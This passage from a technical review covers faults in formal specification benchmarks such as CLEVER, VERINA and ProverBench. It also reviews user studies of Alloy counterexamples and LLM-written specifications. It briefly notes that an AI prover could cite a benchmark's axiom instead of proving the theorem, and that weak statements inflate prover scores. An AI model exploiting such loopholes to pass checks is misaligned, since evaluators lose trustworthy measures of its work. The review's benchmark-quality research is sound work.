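Of the 80 faulty references, 48 have a fault from the first five rows, where the author probably knew what to require but wrote it incorrectly in Lean. Missing parentheses are a good example. Suppose a result must have the right length and, if n is positive, must also start with n. An author might write:

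```
RightLength ∧ n > 0 → StartsWithN
```

Lean parses this as "if the length is right and n is positive, then the result starts with n". A result of the wrong length makes the condition false, so the specification accepts that result. Parentheses around `n > 0 → StartsWithN` would fix this. The formula looks right at a glance, and Lean reports no error.

### What proof attempts reveal

The agents also wrote programs for the reference specifications and tried to prove the programs correct. Such a proof must fail if the specification is impossible to satisfy. At this stage, Claude reported a faulty specification in only 44 of the 81 faulty entries, GPT-5.4 in 41 and Kimi in 39. They raised no false alarms.

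The agents missed so many faulty specifications because they could read the specification before writing the program. If a specification was wrong, they could write a program with the same error and prove that it met the specification. This helps to explain how Claude verified programs for 34 of the faulty entries.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers gave several provers the benchmarks' specifications and example programs, but not the English descriptions. The provers exposed faults in 17 of the 49 CLEVER entries that had a program, but in only 6 of VERINA's 189. Some of these faults were in the programs. The low number for VERINA makes sense if most of its faulty specifications are too weak, as Feng and colleagues found, because a correct program also satisfies a weak specification.

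Proof attempts and the search for wrong outputs therefore complement each other. A proof attempt can fail because of an input that nobody thought to test, while the search can show that a postcondition accepts outputs it should reject.

### Comparing the two lists for CLEVER

Both papers give entry numbers, and they appear to use the same numbering, so it is possible to compare them entry by entry.

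| Entries | Testing | Agentic audit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Faulty reference | Faulty reference |
| 2 (numbers 29 and 30) | Reference too weak | Defensible reading |
| 1 (number 96) | Reference too weak | Sound reference |
| 1 (number 9) | Faulty example program | No fault in the reference |
| 66 | No issue | Faulty reference |

Testing flagged 14 (17.5%) of the 80 references that the audit found faulty. For three of these 14, the two papers seem to describe different faults. According to the audit, the references for entries 44 and 49 are impossible to satisfy when a number base or a modulus is 0, and the reference for entry 89 shifts the letters of a cipher in the wrong direction. Feng and colleagues list all three as too weak. An entry can have several faults, so both papers may be right, but in that case each missed a fault that the other found.

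Entries 29 and 30 require the elements of a list that meet a condition, and their references accept these elements in any order. The third check allows only one correct output, so it treats a reordered list as wrong. The descriptions don't make clear whether order matters. CLEVER acknowledged both entries as issues when Feng and colleagues reported them, but also accepted the audit's verdict that both are defensible, so an acknowledgement is weaker evidence of a fault than it sounds.

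The audit may have missed a fault in entry 96. It classifies the entry's reference specification as sound because Claude proved it equivalent to one Claude had written, but two equivalent specifications can share the same weakness. GPT-5.4 also reported a fault in this reference, although Sosso and colleagues count that report as a false alarm.

Random testing by another group found similarly few faults. Sosso and colleagues cite Goedel-Code-Prover, an AI system for proving programs correct, whose tests found counterexamples for 10 CLEVER entries. Those tests checked a program and its specification together, so some of the faults may be in the programs.

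### Why testing missed 66 references

The audit gives a short description of each fault, which helps to explain why testing overlooked it.

*The test cases don't include the right input.* Judging by the descriptions, about 20 of the 80 references reject every possible output for some input. Testing flagged only two of these, entries 44 and 49, apparently for other reasons. Entry 100, for example, requires the result to be a list of length n but allows n to be negative, and no list has a negative length. Only a test with a negative n would expose this. The task concerns positive numbers, so nobody has a reason to write such a test, and its expected output would be unclear. The fault still matters because it makes every program impossible to prove correct, even one that works for every positive n.

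*The test cases happen to agree with the wrong specification.* Entry 47 asks for the median of a list, but for lists of even length the reference requires the average of the smallest and largest elements. For [1, 2, 3, 4], both values are 2.5. For [1, 2, 3, 10], the median is still 2.5 but the average of the smallest and largest elements is 5.5, so only the second list would expose the fault.

*The search doesn't try the wrong output that would expose the fault.* In entry 110, the answer is the text "YES" or "NO", and the reference always accepts "YES". To expose the fault, the tool has to try "YES" in a test where the correct answer is "NO". It tries the correct output with one character changed, deleted or inserted, which can't turn "NO" into "YES", and random strings, which are very unlikely to be "YES". A tool given the two possible answers would find the fault immediately.

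*The tool can't evaluate the specification.* Some of the missed faults should have been easy to find. Entry 72 has a true-or-false answer, and its reference always accepts false. As with the rotated array, one test whose correct answer is true should be enough. The audit describes the whole specification in entry 85 as vacuously true, so almost any wrong output should expose it. A likely explanation is that Plausible couldn't evaluate these specifications at all. Feng and colleagues mention that CLEVER deliberately uses specifications that a computer can't execute, but they don't report how many of the 161 their tests could handle. The two groups may also have used different versions of the benchmark.

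The last explanation would make testing look worse than it is, because a better way of evaluating specifications might catch many of these faults with the same test cases. Catching faults missed for the other three reasons would take better test cases or a better choice of wrong outputs.

### Thousands of warnings in mathematical benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks of mathematical problems in Lean: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, but most are only warnings. For example, dividing by zero gives 0 in Lean, so the checker tries to prove that each divisor in a statement can't be zero, and reports a finding if it fails. These failed proofs account for 1,518 findings, many of which may be harmless. The researchers labelled 55 arithmetic warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 as real issues and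 13 as false alarms.

Subtraction of natural numbers caused another 796 findings. One FormalMath problem compares two sets of numbers, where a and b are positive integers:

$$M = \{a^2 + 1\}, \qquad N = \{b^2 - 4b + 5\}$$

The claim is that M is a proper subset of N. In ordinary arithmetic this is true, since N contains every element of M and also the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so $b^2 - 4b$ becomes 0 whenever it should be negative:

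| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b^2 - 4b + 5$ in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The same in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The number 2 belongs to M, because $1^2 + 1 = 2$, but it no longer belongs to N. This counterexample makes the formal statement false.

Of the 4,833 findings, 398 come with a certificate that a computer can check. These include 79 counterexamples, which one checker looks for by trying small values, such as integers from −10 to 10. The figure of 398 needs two corrections before it is a useful measure of faulty statements.

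The first concerns axioms. Half of the certified findings, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom asserts something without proof, so an AI system could cite it instead of proving the theorem. This is a good reason to remove it, but it doesn't show that the statement is false or differs from the intent. One of the paper's examples is an axiom stating that if $a > -1$, then

$$-1 < \frac{-a}{1+a}$$

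This is true, because the right-hand side equals $-1 + \frac{1}{1+a}$ and $1 + a$ is positive.

The second correction is for repeated counting. The audit covers 13 versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F, two of which contain the same formal statements in a different arrangement. FormalMath appears both in full and as a selection of 425 problems. For this reason, Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that the totals are not error rates. If we count the full FormalMath, the original ProofNet and one version of each other benchmark, and leave out the axioms, 156 to 169 certified findings remain in about 6,800 problems, or roughly 2.4%. These include 66 to 71 of the counterexamples.

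This percentage is a very low minimum, because the checkers can't compare a statement with its English description. For example, they can't detect that a formalization omits the question of when equality holds. The researchers therefore also asked language models to look for mismatches between the formal and English versions of 92 problems, most of which came from earlier reports of errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of its alarms were correct, so a person would still have to check every alarm from either model.

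Sometimes the fault is in the English text. A ProverBench problem states that the integer solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ satisfy

$$x + u\sqrt{3} = (2 + \sqrt{3})^n, \qquad u = y - 2x$$

The values x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation. With these values, u is 1 and the left-hand side is $\sqrt{3}$. The right-hand side never equals $\sqrt{3}$ for a natural number n, because it is 1 for n = 0 and at least 3.7 for every larger n. The source had swapped x and u. Even a faithful translation of this problem would be false, so a counterexample alone doesn't show whether the mistake is in the source or the translation.

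### How faulty statements change the scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested whether the faults affect what the benchmarks measure. They corrected 20 statements with certified faults and ran two AI provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The sample is small, but the result confirms that impossible problems lower a prover's score.

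Statements that are too weak raise provers' scores. When the researchers replaced weak ProofNet statements with corrected ones, the provers solved fewer. A benchmark can also contain faults that lower scores, and the two effects may partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

In CLEVER, impossible tasks seem to matter more. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct for 104 of the 161 references, or 65%. Among the 78 entries rated sound and feasible in the audit, it succeeded on 70, or 90%. A reader who saw only the 65% figure would considerably underestimate the model.

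### Faults in verified systems

In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined the specifications of six systems that people had verified for actual use and found ten bugs, with at least one in each system. One might expect fewer faults in such systems than in benchmarks, whose authors often write many specifications quickly.

Their methods resemble the ones in this report but work on the specification more directly. One method makes small changes that strengthen the specification and verifies the existing program again. If the program still passes, the original specification may have been too weak, and a developer has to decide whether the stronger version is what they meant. Developers can also write proofs that the specification accepts or rejects particular examples, and an automatic check looks for common oversights. Ten bugs in six systems show that careful verification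 projects have this problem too, but six systems are too few to estimate how common it is.

### Why these counts don't give a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of faults a tool finds divided by the number that exist. Nobody knows how many faults the VERINA and CLEVER benchmarks contain, so the published figures for testing, 13 out of 16 for VERINA (81%) and 14 out of 80 for CLEVER (17.5%), are not detection rates.

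The figure for VERINA is probably too high, because testing helped to compile the list of 16. The rest of the list came from comparing the references with generated specifications, a method that can't reveal a fault that both share. CLEVER's list of 80 came from a separate audit, but entry 96 suggests that it isn't complete either. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say they don't claim to have found every defect in the mathematical benchmarks.

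When researchers plant the faults themselves, as in the experiment behind Nitpick's 54%, they know how many there are to catch. But the most common type of fault in CLEVER, found in 21 references, was a wrong interpretation of the task, and swapping symbols at random rarely produces a sensible specification of a different task.

To get a reliable rate, several people would have to examine every entry of a benchmark independently, without knowing what the tools had reported. They might still disagree about the total, because they would have to decide whether list order matters in entries 29 and 30.

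## Do people understand what the examples show them?

After a tool finds a revealing case, a person still has to notice what is wrong with it and change the right part of the specification. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with Alloy and mostly with students.

### Showing cases that the specification forbids

A model finder normally shows only cases that the specification permits. Psychologists have found that people often learn a concept better by contrasting examples of it with things that don't belong to it. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (2022), Dyer, Nelson and colleagues tested whether such contrasts also help people understand a model finder's output. They recruited 848 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and excluded those whose written answers showed no engagement with the task. On average, 78% of each study's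 participants remained.

The participants never saw a specification. They looked at diagrams and tried to work out the hidden rules. One model describes imaginary blobs that eat and sing, and has four rules:

- Exactly two blobs are eating.
- A blob sings to at most one other blob.
- If a blob sings while eating, the blob it sings to is also eating.
- Blobs never sing in a circle.

Dyer and colleagues produced the forbidden cases by searching for ones that break one constraint and satisfy all the others. An Alloy user can do the same to see whether a constraint forbids too much. Negating all the constraints together would be simpler, but the search could then return a case that breaks several constraints at once, or a nonsensical one in which a blob is also a piece of food. Breaking one constraint at a time produces no case for a constraint that follows from the others, because no case can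 break it alone.

Most participants saw 12 cases. One group saw 12 permitted cases one at a time, as in Alloy, and other groups saw three or six permitted cases at once. For a fourth group, every third case was forbidden and was marked with a label and a red background. Participants then judged which of eight new cases followed the rules (half did). Anyone who made a mistake looked through the cases again and repeated the test.

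Showing several permitted cases at once made almost no difference. Including forbidden cases seemed to help:

| Model | Only permitted cases: first test, second test | Every third case forbidden: first test, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Blobs that eat and sing | 69%, 78% | 77%, 78% |
| Blobs that cook and have children | 69%, 76% | 84%, 84% |
| A spaceship's route | 72%, 77% | 76%, 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. Only the 84% on the first test was significantly better than the result for permitted cases alone. Each group had about 30 members, and Dyer and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

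People with a perfect score on the first test didn't take the second, which makes it look as if those who saw forbidden cases learned nothing from their second attempt. For the singing blobs, this removed eight people from the group that saw forbidden cases and only one from the other. If the first group had 30 members, the remaining 22 must have averaged about 69% on the first test, so they improved as well.

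Participants also had to pick the four real rules from a list of eight. The type of display made no significant difference on this task for any model. Seeing forbidden cases may therefore have helped people sort new cases without helping them recognise the rules in words.

The first two models are identical except for their names. "Sings to" in one is "is a parent of" in the other, so the rule against singing in a circle becomes the rule that nobody is their own ancestor. Most people would assume the ancestor rule anyway, which may explain some of the differences between the scores. The names an author chooses in an ordinary model can also affect which rules a reader takes for granted.

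### Looking for the difference between two cases

Dyer and colleagues also asked seven students who had taken a course that used Alloy to think aloud while they did the same kind of task. One didn't talk enough to provide useful data. The other six typically looked at a forbidden case, guessed which rule it broke, and checked the guess against the permitted cases. Some worked in the other direction.

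Participants also assumed that cases on the same screen were related. One saw two permitted routes with several flights and a forbidden one with a single flight, and suspected a rule about the number of flights. The researchers hadn't chosen those cases to illustrate a common point. A tool that shows cases together therefore has to choose them carefully, or users will look for a pattern that isn't there.

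One of the displays had a button that turned a forbidden case into a very similar permitted one. A participant who switched back and forth between two spaceship routes worked out within moments that the ship can stop at a coloured station only if it carries a transponder of that colour.

The online results for this button were mixed. For the singing blobs, people who had the button did significantly worse on the second test than people who saw only permitted cases. For the spaceship, they had the best average of all seven groups, but the differences between groups weren't significant. The results may be mixed because small diagrams are easy to compare side by side, so the button only helps with larger ones.

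The students also tried a harder model, a town with homes, workplaces, roads and bike paths. The two students with the button each judged 7 of 8 cases correctly on their first attempt, while the other four judged 4 or 5 correctly. But those two dropped to 5 and 4 on their second attempt, so this is at most a hint that the button helped. Online participants, who saw two permitted cases and one forbidden case at a time, averaged 45% on the first town test and 55% on the second, no better than guessing.

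Dyer and colleagues mention Bordeaux, a tool by Montaghami and Rayside that finds pairs of very similar cases, one permitted and one forbidden. Nobody had yet tested it with users.

### The smallest counterexample can mislead

Programmers usually prefer a short bug report to a long one, and several researchers have built model finders that return the smallest instances first. Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, tested this idea in a university logic course. The students had modelled reference counting, a method that frees a memory cell when nothing refers to it any more. Cells that refer to each other in a ring always have a reference, so the method never frees them, even when the program can no longer reach them.

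The students saw counterexamples of this kind and had to write a constraint that rules out all such rings. One group saw only *minimal* counterexamples, from which nothing can be removed. The other saw only *maximal* ones, to which nothing can be added within the scope. Students could return to ordinary Alloy, and many did:

| | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
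| Returned to ordinary Alloy | 28 | 10 |
| Ruled out all rings | 3 | 2 |
| Ruled out only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Wrote something irrelevant | 1 | 8 |

The smallest ring is a single cell that refers to itself. A student who sees only this case can easily conclude that self-reference is the whole problem. The minimal counterexample is correct, but both the right repair and one that is too narrow would rule it out. If the student made the narrow repair and searched again, the next minimal counterexample would be a ring of two cells, which could correct the misunderstanding.

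The maximal counterexamples contained longer rings but also three self-references, which are much easier to see. Alloy draws a two-cell ring as a single line with an arrowhead at each end, so this ring is easy to miss too.

So many students gave up on the special output that the numbers are weak evidence about which version is better. They suggest that students found both frustrating, and many told the researchers so. In earlier studies with online workers, *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* (Danas, 2016) found that minimal counterexamples help in some specific cases and do harm in others.

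### Working on an actual specification

Dyer and colleagues hid the specification from their participants, whereas an Alloy user usually has it open. *An Empirical Study Assessing Software Modeling in Alloy* (Mansoor, Bagheri and colleagues, 2023) gave 30 people three faulty models, along with English descriptions of what the models should express. The models contained ten planted bugs, three of them syntax errors. Seventeen participants were novices. The other 13 either had more than a year of experience or had less but were reasonably confident reading Alloy.

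Novices scored 5.6 out of 10 on average and experienced users scored 8.6. The novices nevertheless used the Analyzer more, averaging 59 recorded actions to the experienced users' 32. An action could be running a command, displaying an instance, or displaying a diagram of the model's structure.

Among the novices, using the Analyzer more went with higher scores. Mansoor and colleagues report a statistically significant regression (p = 0.046) and conclude that both Analyzer actions and edits to the model had a positive effect. Their equation doesn't quite support this:

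$$\text{score} = 4.192 - 0.07 \times \text{edits} + 0.032 \times \text{actions}$$

The number of edits has a *negative* weight in the equation. For the novices' average of 44 edits and 59 actions, the equation also predicts a score of about 3.0, but their average was 5.6. At least one of the numbers is presumably a misprint. Even with the right numbers, the result wouldn't prove that using the Analyzer helped, since persistent people may both run more commands and fix more bugs.

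Sixteen of the participants also had to complete a model of a linked list, including operations for inserting and removing a node. None of the eight novices wrote either operation correctly. Of the eight experienced users, two wrote a correct insertion and three a correct removal.

Mansoor and colleagues say in their summary that participants did not use the Analyzer to improve these models. That is too strong, because their logs record between 31 and 75 actions for seven of the sixteen. But only two participants ran the insertion to see what it did, and neither found the mistake, even though the Analyzer displayed an incorrect result.

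This is the most direct evidence here about unwanted instances, though it comes from only two people. An instance can contain all the information needed to reveal a fault without making the fault easy to see. In one published example of a wrong insertion, the lists before and after the insertion differ in more than the new node. To notice this, the user has to find both lists in the diagram, work out which is which and compare their contents.

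### Which mistakes persist after a counterexample?

Jovanovic and Sullivan analysed exercise submissions from Alloy4Fun, a teaching website that compares each answer with a hidden correct one and shows the learner a counterexample if the two differ. The website collected 97,755 submissions, which is why they mention over 97,000 models in the abstract of their preprint. The published total of 93,283 leaves out empty submissions and those that changed only the diagram settings or the structure of the model.

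Only 25.4% of the submissions were correct. Another 45.3% were valid Alloy but had the wrong meaning, and the rest contained syntax or type errors. The order of the submissions shows what learners did after each kind of fault:

| Fault in a submission | Next submission correct | Next submission has the same kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Only overconstrained | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| Only underconstrained | 14.2% | 51.7% |
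| Both | 8.5% | 57.4% |

Learners corrected overconstrained answers more often than underconstrained ones. Overconstraint is usually harder to notice, but Alloy4Fun has a correct answer to compare with, so it can show learners a case they have wrongly forbidden. Ordinary Alloy users don't get this help unless they write down such a case themselves. The comparison between the two kinds of error is only rough, because the exercises may differ in difficulty and a learner's next submission may belong to a different exercise.

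Choosing the wrong operator was the most common of the frequently repeated mistakes. In one exercise, a component with a dangerous part must itself be dangerous. Twenty learners submitted the first of these formulas, while the second is correct:

```
all c: Component | c.parts in Dangerous => c in Dangerous
all c: Component | some c.parts & Dangerous => c in Dangerous
```

The first formula requires a component to be dangerous if *all* its parts are. It is overconstrained because a component without parts would have to be dangerous. It is also underconstrained because a component with one safe and one dangerous part could count as safe. A counterexample shows a single case, so it reveals only one of these faults. A learner who sees a component without parts might exclude such components and leave the other fault in place.

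Very simple changes rarely fix faults of this kind. Jovanovic and Sullivan automatically made small changes to the faulty submissions, such as replacing one operator, and a single change corrected only 10.9% of them. Learners also mostly made small changes. This works if each counterexample leads them closer to the right formula, but it can also keep them repairing a formula they should rewrite.

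No group of learners worked without counterexamples, so these figures can't show how much the counterexamples helped. The data also don't include what the learners were thinking, and some may have ignored the diagram.

### Would fewer instances or better pictures be enough?

One explanation for people's difficulties is that model finders produce too many instances. Dyer and colleagues recorded how many instances students in a formal methods course viewed, over about 41,000 `run` commands. When students viewed more than one instance, the median was five, and they rarely viewed more than 12. If unwanted instances are rare, students who view so few will usually miss them.

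The number of instances therefore helps to explain why people never see the revealing case, but not why they misunderstand a case in front of them. Alloy4Fun shows learners a counterexample that is certain to reveal a fault, yet they still often repeat the same kind of fault.

Poor diagrams are another possible cause. Alloy uses the same boxes and arrows whatever the model is about, and their positions have no meaning. In the study with singing blobs, 30 of 224 participants still inferred rules from the layout. One suspected that blobs at the bottom could not sing to those at the top.

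In *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024), Prasad, Greenman and colleagues give an example in which the default layout puts a tree's left children on the right and its right children on the left. They also examined comments from students who had used Alloy or a similar tool called Forge, one of whom called the default diagrams "essentially useless for more than 10 or so atoms". Of 58 final projects from one course, 47 had a custom picture, such as a grid for the game Minesweeper. Making one usually meant writing JavaScript, which has little to do with the specification.

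Prasad and colleagues designed a small language, Cope and Drag, that lets users improve the standard diagram step by step. They can say that one object goes to the left of another, that certain objects form a group, or that an icon should replace a box. In the researchers' experiments, these diagrams were more effective than the default ones.

Custom pictures can hide the faults that a user is looking for. Prasad and colleagues call an instance *bad* if it satisfies the written specification but not the one the author is trying to write. A picture designed for correct instances may fail without warning on a bad one. For example, a program that draws binary trees might assume that each node has only one parent and place the node under it. If a faulty model allows two parents, the program could draw just one of the arrows, and the picture would look like a correct tree.

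Better diagrams may help people read large instances, but they don't remove every difficulty. In a second experiment, Danas and colleagues replaced Alloy's diagrams with text, and many participants still blamed the wrong rule for a problem.

### From an instance to the constraint behind it

An instance shows what a specification permits, but not which constraint is responsible or what *must* be true. Nelson, Danas and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Power of "Why" and "Why Not"* that users have to work out for themselves what is necessary. Their tool, Amalgam, lets a user ask why something is present or absent in an instance, and highlights the constraints that explain it. They call this explanation *provenance*.

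Danas and colleagues compared provenance with unsatisfiable cores, which show a set of conflicting constraints. Students received a model of cats, their friends, and a club whose members are exactly the connections of the cat Kitty Bacon. A cat isn't one of its own connections, so Kitty Bacon can't belong to the club. The best repair is to add him to the definition of the club. Changing the definition of "connections" instead would break an earlier part of the exercise.

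| | Core (28 students) | Provenance (35 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the club's definition, correctly | 22 (79%) | 23 (66%) |
| Changed the definition of connections | 0 | 6 (17%) |
| Allowed cats to be their own friends | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Changed nothing | 5 (18%) | 6 (17%) |

The core also highlighted the rule that no cat is its own friend, which provenance left out as unnecessary. Danas and colleagues suspect that this extra information made students think about the whole model and avoid the harmful repair. Chance is another possible reason, because the groups were small.

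In the second experiment, 192 online workers passed a training test and then saw a situation that a set of English rules forbids. They had to identify which rule forbade it. With provenance, 54% succeeded for an address book and 73% for a gradebook, compared with 18% and 43% with a core.

The two experiments seem to disagree because their tasks were different. The online workers had to find the rule that forbids a situation, and highlighting fewer rules makes this easier. The students also had to choose a repair that wouldn't damage the rest of the model, which requires considering more of the model. Even the simpler task was difficult for many workers. For the address book, provenance highlighted only one rule, but 46% of the workers chose a different one.

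Cunha, Macedo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of hints in learning formal specification*, compared counterexamples directly with other kinds of help. The participants were 85 undergraduates with some background in logic. In the first session, they had up to five minutes for each of 12 tasks, in which they corrected faulty Alloy specifications. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

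- no hints;
- the precise location of the error;
- a counterexample;
- an English description of what the faulty specification says.

The researchers had selected the counterexamples by hand, kept them small and labelled each one with whether a correct specification should accept it. These counterexamples were probably better than those a tool would normally display, but only the hints about location improved performance. When the students wrote specifications without hints a week later, none of the earlier hints had a significant effect.

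With about 21 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of counterexamples. It supports the idea that people need a link between a case and the part of the specification that causes it. But a tool can locate an error exactly only if it has something to compare the specification with, such as the teacher's correct answer. Someone writing a new specification has no such answer, though they may have an assertion or a few examples, from which a tool like the one in *FLACK* can only estimate which line is wrong.

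Faster feedback could provide a weaker link between a specification and its instances. Mansoor and colleagues noticed that participants usually changed one line and then ran the model again. They suggest that the Analyzer could rerun the model automatically after every change, so that users see the effect at once. Dyer and colleagues made a prototype that works in the other direction. The user adds or removes an arrow in an instance, and the tool shows whether the specification still permits that instance. They hadn't tested the prototype with users.

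### Do these results apply to experts?

Most of the participants were students or online workers, because experts are hard to recruit. Danas and colleagues handed out well over a hundred short surveys at a conference with many Alloy experts, and received two replies.

Experience helps with some tasks. In the study by Mansoor and colleagues, the lowest score among experienced users was 6 out of 10, while some novices scored below 2. However, the planted bugs were only one or two lines long, and an English description of the model was available. Most experienced users failed when they had to write the list operations themselves. Some in the experienced group had used Alloy for less than a year, so the group may not represent people who build large models for a living.

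Experts also usually know the subject and what the specification is supposed to express, which the studies with hidden rules withheld from their participants. This knowledge should make a strange instance easier to notice. It helps less if they have misunderstood the requirement, because an instance that reflects the misunderstanding will look normal to them.

Experts probably also have trouble with large models. The town model had at most six homes, six workplaces and six residents, yet four of the six students with Alloy training did no better than guessing at telling its real rules from false ones. Industrial models can be much larger, although their users know more about the subject than a student seeing an invented town for the first time.

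Experts can avoid some of these difficulties by asking narrower questions, as in the Nitpick tests of the C++ memory model. A yes-or-no answer about one particular result is easier to judge than a large diagram that may contain something unexpected.

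## Who judges the examples when an AI system wrote the specification?

When a tool finds a case that a specification permits, something outside the specification has to determine whether the author intended it. This is called the *oracle problem*. If a person wrote the specification, that person can usually act as the oracle. But a language model can now write both the specification and its test cases from an informal description, and then the model's reading of the description replaces the author's intent.

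Suppose a teacher asks for a program that returns the second-highest mark in a list. For the marks [5, 5, 3] she wants 5, because two students got the top mark. A language model writes a specification that counts equal marks only once and so requires 3, along with the test [5, 5, 3] → 3. This test passes all three checks described earlier. The precondition allows the input, and the postcondition accepts 3 and rejects every other output, including the 5 the teacher wanted.

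The teacher could notice the mistake by reading the test. But if the model's tests contain only lists without repeated marks, such as [1, 4, 2] → 2, both readings give the same results, so every test is correct even though the specification is wrong.

### When one model writes both

Feng and colleagues measured how often this process produces a wrong specification. The language model that drafts the specification takes some of its tests from the task description and generates the rest. A language-model judge looks for common mistakes before the three checks begin.

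They ran the system on 188 tasks from VERINA and compared each result with the benchmark's own specification. They counted two specifications as equivalent if the preconditions agree on every input and the postconditions agree whenever the precondition holds. The same comparison revealed some of VERINA's faulty references.

| Result of the comparison | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 150 |
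| Different because the reference is faulty | 16 |
| Slightly different precondition, but acceptable | 14 |
| Ambiguous task, and both readings are defensible | 3 |
| Restriction that the task doesn't mention | 2 |
| Incorrect | 3 |

The paper's totals don't match this list. It puts the first four rows at 169 (89.9%), but they add up to 183 (97.3%). The mistake probably came from leaving out the 14 preconditions, which gives exactly 169. The paper also says that only the last row contains genuine errors, but it counts five, which is the sum of the last two rows. The error rate is therefore 1.6% or 2.7%, depending on whether an unrequested tie-breaking rule counts as an error.

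Seven errors got past the judge, and testing caught two of them. This isn't a fair measure of testing on its own, because the judge had already removed the errors it recognised, and testing might have caught many of those too. The sample is also very small. In one further case, the tests violated the specification's precondition, which the judge had also overlooked.

The three incorrect specifications are all overconstrained, and their tests happened to satisfy the extra constraints. The faults include an unfounded limit on a frequency and an input limit that the model applied to the output. For example, suppose a task is to add up numbers that are each at most 100, and the specification also requires the *sum* to be at most 100. The test [10, 20] → 30 passes, but [60, 70] → 130 would fail. The search for wrong outputs can't find such faults, because an extra constraint only makes the postcondition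 reject more of them.

More tests would expose this fault only if one of them went over the limit. A model that has assumed the limit is unlikely to write such a test, as is a human author who has made the same assumption.

The first row may also include errors, because the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both specifications share. Feng and colleagues warn that VERINA may have been in the models' training data, since it has long been public. A model that has memorized a reference can reproduce it without deriving it from the task, so the error rate on new tasks may be higher.

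### Tests from outside the model

Tests that don't come from the model avoid the shared misreading. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used such tests in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* to evaluate specifications for 164 Python tasks. Six language models wrote the specifications in Rocq, another proof assistant. An existing test suite supplied an average of 756 correct input/output pairs per task. The researchers added ten wrong outputs per task by making small changes to a correct program and recording the outputs that changed.

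A language model then had to prove in Rocq that a specification accepts each correct pair. It doesn't matter much if the same model also wrote the specification, because Rocq checks the proof. The model can't get a bad specification through that check, although it could easily accept a bad test if it judged the tests itself.

Yang and colleagues stress that a failed proof is much harder to interpret, because either the specification or the prover may be at fault. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications that passed every stage. The researchers had also written and reviewed 164 specifications by hand, and with the same model as the prover, only 50 of those passed all the tests with correct outputs. Most of the other 114 are presumably fine, so a generated specification that fails may well be fine too.

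The method treats wrong outputs differently. The prover model first judges whether the specification accepts a wrong output, and attempts a proof only if the answer is yes. If it wrongly judges that the specification rejects the output, Rocq has no proof to check. For all six models, every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also passed this stage. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications which pass all the correct cases are usually precise enough. That may be true for simple tasks, but the prover model may also have missed some weak specifications.

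These results are also weak evidence about misreadings, because the models received a correct program along with each description. With the program, a model doesn't have to guess whether equal marks count once or twice. Someone who wants a specification for a program that doesn't exist yet has no correct program to give the model. Yang and colleagues note that their method would also work with correct and incorrect examples from a user, which would make the user the oracle again.

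### A counterexample doesn't show who made the mistake

A counterexample to a translated theorem can come from a bad translation or from a false claim in the source, as in the ProverBench problem with the swapped variables.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, separate the possibilities by using claims whose truth they already know:

| | Prover proves the formal statement | Prover refutes the formal statement |
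|---|---|---|
| Informal claim is true | No fault detected | The translation introduced an error |
| Informal claim is false | The translation hid an error | No fault detected |

The paper calls an error that the translation introduces *error induction* and one that it hides *silent correction*. "No fault detected" doesn't mean the translation is faithful. A system that translated every true claim as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would never show a fault in this table.

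They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, and had GPT-5.2 change each step slightly to make it false. Language models judged 97.8% of these changes successful. GPT-5.2 was one of the judges of its own changes, so the check by people matters more. Four annotators labelled a sample of 219 items and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9%. Where they disagreed, GPT-5.2 was usually stricter.

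Eight AI systems then translated both versions of each step into Lean, and an AI prover tried to prove or refute the results. The four specialised translation systems often turned a false step into a provable statement. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did this most often on the three harder collections of problems. The four general-purpose models, which include Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so less often. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training the specialised systems to produce statements that Lean can prove.

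"Silent correction" is a slightly misleading name, because the translation doesn't always correct the error. One step assumes that $3^x = 5$, and its correct version contains the number 45. A system called Kimina made x a real number when it translated this version, but a natural number when it translated a false version with 51 in place of 45. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false version became vacuously true and could be proved with the wrong number still in it.

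The researchers repeated the experiment with changes made by simple text rules, such as replacing a number. On the harder collections, the share of altered steps that became provable in Goedel's translation rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points. They suggest that these cruder errors are easier for Goedel to detect and repair. Part of the increase may also come from changes that leave a claim true, such as turning "17 is odd" into "13 is odd", because a faithful translation of a true claim is provable.

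Someone formalizing a new conjecture doesn't know which row of the table applies, so a counterexample could mean that either the conjecture or its formalization is wrong. Testing a deliberately false claim can still help. The extreme value theorem fails on an open interval, but the version with swapped quantifiers remains provable there. Changing the set to an open interval therefore exposes a weakness that no search for counterexamples to the original theorem could find. It is safer to make this change in the formal statement, because a language model may translate the altered sentence differently, as Kimina did.

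### Deciding where the fault lies

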